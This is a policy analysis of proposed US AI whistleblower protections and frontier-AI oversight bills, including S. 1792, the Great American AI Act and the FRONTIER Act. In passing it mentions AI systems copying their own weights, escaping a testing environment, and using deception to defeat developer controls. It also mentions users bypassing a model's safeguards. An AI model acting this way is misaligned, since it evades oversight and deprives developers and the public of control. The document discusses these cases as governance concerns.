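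False results would have been even harder to detect. In a review, the under secretary would apply standard rubrics to the developer's own results, in what Hassan's office calls a "take-home test". A suspicious reviewer could demand more materials, arguably including the model itself, and repeat the test. But the reviewer would need a reason for suspicion, and the under secretary did not have to open a review. The bill mentions procedures for verifying companies' reports only in connection with cybersecurity, and it gives the Office no express power to inspect premises or interview staff.

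Hassan's office compared the proposed evaluations to CFIUS, but CFIUS has more ways to discover what companies leave out. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 describes a search for unreported deals that draws on public tips, classified reporting, commercial databases and other sources. The committee identified thousands of possible cases that year, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. It also monitors companies that have agreed to security conditions. In 2025, its member agencies made 40 site visits and interviewed both executives and ordinary staff during them.

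Even so, CFIUS sometimes depends on someone outside government. In 2022 MineOne, a company under majority Chinese ownership, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and set up a cryptocurrency mine there. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024), the company filed with CFIUS only after a public tip had led to an investigation. President Biden then ordered it to sell the land. The tip reportedly came from Microsoft, which has a data centre nearby (Morrison Foerster, *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*). An AI office would have depended more on employees, who have more to lose than Microsoft did, because a deleted test result is probably invisible to anyone outside the company, unlike the construction of a cryptocurrency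 mine.

CFIUS has also caught false filings. In 2024 it imposed a $1.25 million penalty, then the maximum, on a party whose submissions contained five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. CFIUS credits its own investigation but does not say what prompted the investigation. The case shows that a government body can detect forgery without a publicly known whistleblower. However, CFIUS had financial records and signatures to check, whereas there may be nothing outside an AI developer's own computers to check an evaluation result against.

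The Office could have prohibited the release of a dangerous model even if the company had broken no rule, a power the Department of Energy lacks under S. 2938. Suppose a model passed the official evaluation, but an employee found a simple way to make it help with a biological weapon. The under secretary could have prohibited its release, but only through a review that had to end within 90 days. If the employee came forward in the fourth month, the Office would have had no express power to withdraw the model. Even an employee who came forward in time would have taken a legal risk, because there was no violation to report.

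### The narrow scope

The sponsors deliberately limited the framework to weapons and cyberattacks. In their April letter, they acknowledged fraud, bias, disinformation and threats to jobs, and presented the framework as an addition to proposals on those subjects. They cited warnings about weapons from defence, intelligence and energy officials, along with testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond. The senators also wanted to preserve the American industry's lead and avoid shutting out new companies. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney called the plan a starting point that would not hamper innovation. Some companies still thought it went too far. Roll Call reported that IBM opposed any licensing regime and preferred to let courts hold developers and users liable for harm.

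MIRI (2024), in comments to Romney's office, called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with people misusing AI. A model might also cause harm by acting in ways neither its developer nor its user intended, for example by copying its own weights to another computer. Because such harm could occur during training or internal use, MIRI wanted tests for it from the training stage onward. It also asked for external audits, arguing that AI companies should not be "grading their own homework", but did not ask for whistleblower protection.

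The bill instead left the test to developers and barred the under secretary from requiring evaluations for any risk outside the five categories. An engineer who saw a model try to copy itself during an internal test would usually have had no violation to report, unless the incident also revealed a breach of the cybersecurity standards for protecting weights. The Office could have used the information in its study of unforeseen AI risks, which was due within three years of enactment and every two years after that.

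MIRI's criticism of the computing threshold also affects which employees could report a violation. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, well below the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to adjust the figure quickly. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend a change to Congress, at least once every two years. Until Congress acted, staff at a company whose model was equally dangerous but used less computing power would have had no breach of the Act to report.

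## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a standalone bill

The Senate proposals described so far would regulate developers but leave out their employees. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people in every state who report AI dangers, but it would not regulate developers or require anyone to investigate the reports. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1792, and it has a House companion, H.R. 3460. BillTrack50 lists seven Senate sponsors from both parties and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced.

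### What a worker could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no computing threshold, so it would also protect staff whose model falls just short of 10^26 operations, who would have no breach to report under S. 2938 or S. 5616.

The bill protects reports about any AI-related violation of federal law. It also protects reports about security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. That would have covered the weaknesses Saunders saw at OpenAI, whether or not they were illegal. The provision that LawAI considers most important protects reports that a company did not "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger". The danger may be to national security or to the public's health or safety.

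In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) trace the danger standard to section 2302 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the civil servants' statute. They point out that courts applying the standard have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass the bill, wrote their analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.

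Gitau and colleagues mainly object that S. 1792 does not exactly copy the standard for civil servants. A civil servant needs evidence of the danger, but an AI employee would also have to allege that the company did not respond to it appropriately. Gitau and colleagues know of no precedent for this requirement in federal whistleblower law. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and they expect companies to cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

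Gitau and colleagues overstate the problem a little when they write that the whistleblower must establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill also protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct they report qualifies, so a whistleblower who made an honest mistake about either would not lose protection. But the wording could leave out the first person to notice a danger. If an engineer finds it on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so arguably it has not failed to. Removing the words about the company's response, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would fix this.

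Workers could report to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Outside the company, they could go to a member or committee of Congress, the Attorney General, the "appropriate regulatory official", or a regulatory or law enforcement agency. Workers who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back, damages, and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

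### What happens after a protected report

Luskin places the AI bill in a line of industry-specific whistleblower laws, after those for nuclear energy and airlines. But the nuclear and airline industries already had safety regulators when Congress protected their workers. Wilson and colleagues describe how, in aviation, the Labor Department handles retaliation complaints while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the safety problem and can impose sanctions. S. 1792 would provide a process for retaliation complaints but no equivalent of the FAA's role.

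The bill also borrows the aviation law's complaint procedure but changes who is notified. The Labor Department must notify the FAA when a worker files a complaint under the aviation law. Under S. 1792, it would notify only those named in the complaint, including the employer, so no safety agency would automatically learn of the case.

The bill would work well in the withheld-test case if Congress had also passed a testing law. Suppose S. 1792 and S. 2938 were both in force, and an engineer told the Department of Energy that their company had ignored the Department's request for a bad test result. Withholding the result would violate federal law, so S. 1792 would protect the engineer's report in every state, including those with narrow whistleblower statutes. The Department could then demand the result and seek a fine.

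The two bills would work together in this way even though neither mentions the other, because S. 1792 covers "any violation of Federal law" related to AI. If Congress created a new duty for developers in 2028, employees could report breaches of it from the first day, without a new whistleblower clause. This is an advantage of a standalone bill, but S. 1792 does not require any tests. If it were the only law in force, withholding a test result would not usually be a violation, although lying about one to a federal agency would be. An employee who reported a withheld result would have to argue that it revealed a substantial and specific danger, as in the lawful-danger case.

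An employee might believe that a model gives effective help with biological weapons when the company is about to release it legally. S. 1792 would protect a report about this, but state laws that cover only violations would not. The employee might first tell a manager, and some companies would then delay the release. If the company did not, the employee would have to choose someone in government to tell.

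The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, is the government office best able to understand the report, but reporting to it may not be safe. CAISI tests models but does not regulate companies, so a company could argue that CAISI is not a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" and that the report was therefore unprotected. The FBI clearly qualifies but would have no crime to investigate. Members of Congress also qualify, and a committee could hold a hearing or subpoena the test results, though probably not before a release planned for next week.

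Whoever received the report could ignore it, because S. 1792 has no equivalent of the deadlines and duty to investigate in the civil servants' statute. The bill also would not give anyone power to stop the release. Officials might find a power to act in another law, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Fable 5. The bill could therefore still affect the model, but only if a credible report persuaded an official who had such a power to use it.

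An employee who hands over test data to report a danger would take a legal risk, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal, so the immunity might not apply. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the employee had lost the bill's protection too. Congress could prevent this with one sentence extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

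If the company fired the employee, the Labor Department would investigate the dismissal, not the model. Such investigations can take years. Wilson and colleagues report that the one into Boeing's treatment of the whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four. The option to go to court after 180 days should prevent the worst delays, but a worker could miss the deadline for filing with the Labor Department. The aviation procedure sets that deadline at 90 days, and the same limit would probably apply here, even though S. 1792 allows years for the later court action.

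The bill's sponsors present it as only part of a system of oversight. Senator Coons complained that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do, and called the bill "a critical tool, among others" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to add the protections to the annual defence bill, S. 4784. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists their proposal, Senate amendment 6115, among more than 200 amendments to the bill. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which meant senators could still call it up later.

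S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and provides for reinstatement and double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues nonetheless consider the amendment stronger because it extends to contractors and includes meaningful remedies. Its contractor coverage would be a notable improvement only if it also included people who work for a contracting firm. Neither the amendment nor the original bill would create a regulator.

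This year's defence bill has run into disputes unrelated to AI. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Democrats blocked S. 4784 from advancing on July 14. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House also arranged to attach a voter identification measure that had stalled in the Senate.

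In August, Sayidali and colleagues still regarded the defence bill as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Senate does not appear to have voted on amendment 6115 since then. Unless Congress passes the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Which gaps need a regulator

In its guide to whistleblower legislation, LawAI wrote that S. 1792 "checks almost all of the boxes." Gitau and colleagues also rate the bill highly but propose many amendments. Congress could make most of these changes without creating an AI regulator.

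One gap in S. 1792 concerns outside evaluators. Researchers at an independent organisation testing a model before release may see the developer hide bad results or design a test to make the model look safer. The bill would stop the researchers' own employer from punishing them for telling the government, but the developer does not employ them and could still retaliate by ending their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence the person's work through a contract.

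Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that Congress should settle this in the bill's text. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the provision, protested, and Congress amended it in 2010.

Even with better drafting, evaluators would still depend on the developers they test. A developer could choose not to invite a troublesome organisation back, and its reason would be hard to prove. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the evaluators and requiring developers to give them access.

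Breaches of state AI law would be easier to cover. S. 1792 covers only violations of federal law, although states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. An engineer working remotely for a California developer from a state with a narrow whistleblower statute might have no protection for reporting a breach of SB 53. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws, and point out that the statute protecting civil servants covers "any law". They also propose adding state regulators as recipients of reports, but the bill may already include them, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without limiting this to federal agencies. A federal regulator would help only if Congress imposed matching federal duties on developers.

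The bill also sets no fine for retaliation, so a company that punished a whistleblower would pay only what it owed that person. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic. Double back pay for an engineer out of work for a year would come to about $1.1 million if courts counted equity and about half that if they did not. The law on unvested equity is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to expressly include it in back pay.

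They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Individuals who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. The Labor Department and prosecutors could enforce these penalties without AI expertise. To penalize the danger itself, Congress would first have to make the company's conduct illegal.

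Several other proposals would make retaliation easier to prove or harder to carry out. California presumes that an employer is retaliating if it punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues propose the same rule at the federal level. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where it might matter. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sex discrimination against a colleague, which the executive denies. Under a 90-day presumption, OpenAI would have had to prove its explanation if the objections qualified as protected reports.

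Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who help a colleague make a report or who refuse to break the law. They want workers on visas to get temporary permission to stay in the country if an employer retaliates by withdrawing its sponsorship. That would require help from the Department of Homeland Security, but not from an AI regulator.

A regulator could contribute most to reporting channels. The bill does not require anyone to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), published just before Grassley introduced the bill, had called for anonymous and confidential reporting inside companies. Congress could add that requirement just by changing the bill's text, but a confidential channel to government also needs an office to run it. Gitau and colleagues do not propose such an office or a duty to investigate.

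Gitau and colleagues propose to protect workers who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. They present this as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely while employees could still warn the public. Under S. 1792, it would be hard to tell when an official channel had failed. An employee who wrote to the FBI and heard nothing for a month could not know whether agents were investigating or had never opened the message. Gitau and colleagues would require the employee to wait a "reasonable period". If reports went to an office with a legal deadline for replying, the employee, and later a court, would have a definite date for judging whether the channel had failed.

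## The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act

Unlike the Senate's oversight proposals, the Great American AI Act contains a whistleblower provision. Section 113 of the draft would protect workers across the AI industry who report violations of federal law. Most of its wording comes from Grassley's bill, but it omits that bill's clause on "substantial and specific" danger. It also does little to connect workers with the regulator that the rest of the draft would create.

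Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4, 2026, with the support of two more members from each party. They wanted comments before introducing a formal bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and most of it deals with subjects other than whistleblowing, such as education, jobs and research.

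The draft was a compromise that preempted state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties on developers. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking abilities. Obernolte already knew the danger standard because he had introduced the House version of Grassley's bill, as LawAI noted in 2025.

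### The regime around the section

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* defines a frontier developer as a company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. Companies with revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

Within a year of enactment, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Any frontier developer that released a new model would have to publish a report on it, including the results of the risk assessments made under its framework. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a failure of its safeguards, to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them. A violation could cost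 up to $1 million a day.

Large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI, at least every six months. The IVO would check whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework. It would also judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The draft defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

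CAISI would license the IVOs, write rules for them and receive their reports. The draft authorises $100 million a year for this and CAISI's other work, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but their general laws would remain in force.

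The duty to follow the published framework matters most to potential whistleblowers, because it turns a company's promises into federal obligations. If a framework requires a safety board to approve every release, an employee who reports that managers released a model without the board's approval is reporting a violation of federal law.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. This partly addresses LawAI's worry that protecting reports about company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Bullock points out that California cannot set such a minimum under its own law, so xAI can comply with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

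### What section 113 protects

Section 113 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, and sets no minimum for revenue or computing power. It therefore applies to a start-up with ten staff, a bank that uses AI to assess loans, and an IVO.

The worker must have reported an "AI violation" or conduct that the worker reasonably believed was one. The draft defines an AI violation as a violation of federal law, or of related rules and regulations, connected with developing, deploying or operating AI. This includes breaches of older laws as well as of the draft's own duties. For example, an employee of a software company could report that its hiring tool breaks federal discrimination law.

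This definition leaves out security lapses and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, the two categories in the U.S. Senate bill that cover conduct that may be legal. Some security weaknesses would still be reportable, because a large developer's framework must describe how the company protects its model weights. A company that promised strict access controls and did not maintain them would be in breach. But an engineer with the same worries as Saunders would have no violation to report if the company had promised little.

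Workers could report to the same people inside the company and the same officials outside it as under Grassley's bill. The section does not mention the press or the public.

The remedies and complaint procedure also match those in Grassley's bill, including double back pay and the option of going to federal court after 180 days. The worker could ask for a jury and would have to sue within three years of learning the relevant facts and within six years of the retaliation. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

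Unlike the sections on CAISI, transparency, audits and preemption, which all end after three years, section 113 has no end date.

### How little connects it to the regulator

Section 113 defines its own terms and repeats, word for word, the definition of artificial intelligence at the start of the draft. It does not mention CAISI, IVOs or frontier developers. Congress could move it into a separate bill almost unchanged. Its main link to the new regime is the phrase "any violation of Federal law", which would automatically cover breaches of the new duties. Grassley's bill would likewise cover breaches of any testing or reporting law that Congress passed.

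The regulator would still help whistleblowers in two ways. Under Grassley's bill alone, a company could argue that reports to CAISI are unprotected because it is not a regulatory agency. That argument would be much weaker under the draft, because CAISI would license auditors and write binding rules. CAISI could also expand what section 113 protects by writing new rules, since breaking one would count as an AI violation. A standalone bill could not do this without a regulator to write the rules.

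Section 113 borrows the aviation procedure with the same change as Grassley's bill, so the Labor Department would notify the people named in a retaliation complaint, but nobody would have to tell CAISI. The daily fines would apply only to breaches of the transparency and audit sections. The IVOs would also check compliance with only those two sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had fired a whistleblower.

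Section 111 of the draft, which is separate from the whistleblower section, would give CAISI 180 days to set up a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Employees could presumably use it as members of the public. CAISI would have to restrict access to these reports, although state attorneys general could ask to receive them. It would have to review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so it could lawfully leave an employee's report unread.

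The channel and the protection also cover different things. Suppose an engineer discovers that users can bypass a model's safeguards, which counts as a critical safety incident, and reports it to CAISI two days later. The company has 15 days to file its own report, so it has not yet broken the reporting rule. The engineer has used the channel as intended, but section 113 may not protect the report. An engineer who waited until the company missed its deadline would have a stronger claim to protection.

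A separate channel, open only to large frontier developers, would receive reports about catastrophic risks from a company's use of its own models, including internal use. An employee who thought one of these reports was misleading would have to contact CAISI another way.

### What an auditor could do with a report

IVOs could be very useful to an employee who wanted someone to investigate. A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. If new information led the IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would then have seven days to respond. Grassley's bill gives no one a comparable duty.

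The auditors could also consider dangers that don't involve breaking a rule, because they must assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate as well as legal. A safety researcher could explain in an interview why a test had missed a dangerous capability, and the auditor would probably understand the problem better than an FBI agent would.

Section 113 does not clearly protect that conversation, however. An IVO is a private company rather than a regulatory agency, so its audit is not an agency investigation. The researcher could argue that the auditor is "another individual working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct, since the developer hired the IVO. But the draft requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, so a court might reject that argument. Congress could remove the doubt by adding licensed IVOs to the list of recipients.

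An employee could instead report to CAISI, which could order an extra audit to verify compliance or examine a significant change in risk. CAISI would not have to order an audit, but this power would let it investigate a tip without inspectors of its own.

Much would depend on how independent the auditors were. Bullock argues that when AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as under Illinois law, auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The draft also lets developers choose their IVO, but CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke licences. For an IVO that ignored an employee's warning, losing its licence would be a greater risk than lawsuits over a later catastrophe, because the draft makes IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

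The draft also forbids auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations in their reports, so an IVO employee who reported a falsified audit would be protected from retaliation by the IVO. The developer could still hire a different IVO next time, but it would have to give the new auditors the same access. In that respect, they would be better off than outside evaluators under Grassley's bill.

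### Whether reports of danger count

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far for governing frontier AI, but calls its lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect". Bullock argues that section 113 protects only people who report violations of federal law. Most frontier AI employees work in California, where state law already protects such reports, so the federal protection adds little. Employees lack protection for reporting serious risks that are legal, and section 113 does not provide it.

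The argument about danger is probably right in practice, but the text is less clear than Bullock suggests. Besides AI violations, section 113 covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil servants' statute. Those paragraphs protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so an employee could argue that section 113 includes the danger standard by reference.

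If a court agreed, section 113 would in some ways be broader than Grassley's bill. The employee would not have to allege that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, the requirement that Gitau and colleagues most wanted to remove. The two paragraphs also cover refusals to obey an order to break the law and violations of "any law", which could include state AI laws. But they do not list national security, so a danger to national security would be covered only if it also threatened public health or safety.

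The wording of the civil servants' statute makes this reading difficult. The statute protects federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. Under its test for a worker's belief, an observer must be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" show a danger, and a private company's release of a model is not an action of the government. A court could decide that a disclosure "under" those paragraphs must come from a civil servant.

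But that interpretation would give the reference almost no effect in a section about people who work for businesses, and courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect. The words "any other" also suggest that the drafters wanted to protect more than reports of AI violations.

The sponsors' explanation favours the narrow reading. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention danger. The drafters also worked from Grassley's definition and removed its danger clause. An employee could win with the broader reading, but only after a lawsuit, and employees need a clearer answer when they are deciding whether to report.

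### Whether the section is redundant

In the withheld-test case, a developer tests a model under its framework, finds that the model gives effective help with biological weapons, and leaves the result out of the report it publishes at release. This would violate the draft, which would require the company to publish the result. If the company had a lawful reason to redact it, such as public safety, it would have to describe and justify the redaction. An employee could therefore check the company's website for the result or a notice of the redaction. Under S. 2938, by contrast, the employee might not know whether the government had asked for the result.

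Section 113 would protect an employee who reported the omission. Bullock's redundancy argument is strong in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers breaches of federal law and, as a general law, would probably survive preemption. But Section 113 would still add double back pay there, cover independent contractors and prevent a company from sending the dispute to private arbitration. LawAI's own guide warns that companies can use agreements with employees to neutralise whistleblower statutes.

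The argument is weaker in other states. An engineer working remotely from Georgia might have to show that the omission was a crime to get any protection under state law. Section 113 would protect that engineer on the same terms as a colleague in San Francisco, and it would also cover the staff of IVOs, who might work in any state. Bullock concedes that a flawed federal provision is at least slightly better than none.

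Bullock's criticism is stronger when a developer's conduct is dangerous but lawful. Suppose the developer publishes the bad result, its IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, and the developer releases the model anyway. The draft requires the developer to describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", so doing nothing may be legal. Bullock makes a related criticism of the audit section, which leaves unclear what happens when a company ignores an auditor's recommendations.

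CAISI would already have the IVO's report, but an engineer might know something the auditor missed, such as that the model becomes far more dangerous after cheap additional training. If the engineer told CAISI, section 113 would protect the disclosure only under the broad reading of the section's reference to the civil servants' statute. CAISI could order another audit but could not block the model. It could try to use its power to write rules on when companies must take corrective action. Breaking such a rule would be an AI violation, which employees could safely report. Bullock doubts that courts would accept so broad a use of that power.

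### The case in the section's favour

Section 113 covers the whole industry, grants rights that cannot be waived, and does not expire. These are strengths, though each is worth less than it first appears.

Section 113 covers the whole industry, which is a clear advantage over SB 53, which protects only certain staff at frontier developers. But the draft's new duties apply only to frontier developers, and the strictest apply only to large ones. If a company with revenue of $40 million trained a model above the computing threshold, section 113 would protect its staff, but the company would not have to publish any test results. An employee who wanted to report a hidden result would need to find a breach of some other federal law.

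Under the ban on waivers, an employer could not use a nondisclosure agreement as a defence against a retaliation claim. Grassley's bill contains the same ban. Sayidali and colleagues, who welcome the draft's protections "to an extent", object that these bills help employees only after they have spoken up. They cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

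Under financial law, imposing such an agreement is itself a violation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the rule. The draft would create a regulator that could do something similar for AI, but it gives CAISI no role in enforcing section 113. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that these bills leave out unpaid outside testers and do not expressly forbid companies from taking back a whistleblower's equity.

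Because section 113 has no end date, it would protect employees from delayed retaliation. If someone reported a violation in the second year and the company fired them in the fourth, the section would still apply. New reports would be more difficult after the third year, because the duties to publish results, follow a framework and hire auditors would have expired unless Congress renewed them. Hiding a test result after that would usually no longer be a violation. Large developers would have faced only about four rounds of audits by then, because the first would not be due until a year after enactment.

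A longer-lasting danger clause would have avoided much of this problem. An employee could use it as easily in the fourth year as in the first, because it would not depend on the expired duties.

### Comparison with the state laws

Trahan's office presents the draft as raising the leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. In their joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors credit the states with "serious work" but argue that AI's risks cross state lines.

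The draft would extend protection to workers in every state, but California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 go further in two respects, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank. Both state laws require frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to provide a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously.

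Those duties would help employees before any retaliation. Section 113 would not reassure an employee who had never heard of it, and one who feared dismissal might rather stay anonymous than win back the job two years later. The draft's confidential channel at CAISI would offer some of the same benefit, but only for critical safety incidents. SB 53 also protects some reports of catastrophic danger that involve no violation, and section 113 may not protect such reports.

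Before the draft appeared, a coalition that included whistleblower groups argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that Congress must never trade federal AI whistleblower protections for preemption. The draft makes that trade, and its protections are narrower than those in Grassley's bill, which the coalition supported.

Bullock reported in July that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix the whistleblower section and the weak enforcement of audits. Restoring Grassley's danger clause to the definition of an AI violation would take only a few lines.

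## The FRONTIER Act: protection dropped from the package

Seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan turned its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and left out the whistleblower section. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel to report a dangerous incident, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for doing so. The bill would also displace parts of California's SB 53, which has its own whistleblower rules.

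### From draft to bill

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

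| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
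| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, so it would include the company with $40 million in revenue that was not subject to the June draft's duties. The annual auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough.

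A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over the role that the draft gave to CAISI. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, instead of 15 days.

The bill also adds an emergency power that the draft lacked. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

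The draft's oversight duties and its preemption of state law would both have ended after three years. H.R. 9925 sets no end date for either.

### The missing section

None of the bill's nine sections deals with whistleblowers, and the words "whistleblower" and "retaliation" do not appear in it. The bill mentions a developer's employees only once, in a clause about what the annual auditor must examine. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in July that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is correct for most violations, but the incident channel would accept reports of incidents that a company had illegally kept quiet.

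The section-by-section summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office does not mention the removal. Neither lead sponsor seems hostile to whistleblower protection. Obernolte had introduced the House version of Grassley's bill, and Bullock had reported that Trahan's office might be willing to fix the draft's section.

Committee politics may partly explain why the section was dropped. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. The House version of Grassley's bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm. The dropped section would have sent retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, so keeping it would probably have brought in that third committee and given it a chance to delay the bill. The committee assignments are only circumstantial evidence, but if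 they did play a part, bundling has a practical drawback, because Congress divides technology and employment law between committees.

The bill kept some outside support after the removal. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and its audits.

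### Reporting an incident without protection

The public incident channel is almost unchanged from the draft, so employees could presumably use it. Officials would still not have to review what employees sent.

In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident. It does not define the phrase, but an escape like this would probably qualify.

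Suppose a company decides that a similar escape does not qualify and files nothing, and an engineer who disagrees reports it to the Under Secretary. If the company finds out and fires the engineer, H.R. 9925 gives the engineer no complaint procedure or right to sue, and it imposes no fine on the company.

State laws such as California's might still protect the engineer, but, as under the draft, there may be no violation to report until the company misses its deadline. The shorter deadline reduces that wait from 15 days to three. But developers' incident reports are confidential, so an engineer may not be able to check whether the company has filed one.

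H.R. 9925 would count fewer dangers as incidents than the draft did. The draft included the discovery that users can bypass a model's safeguards. The bill lists only theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's use of deceptive techniques to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

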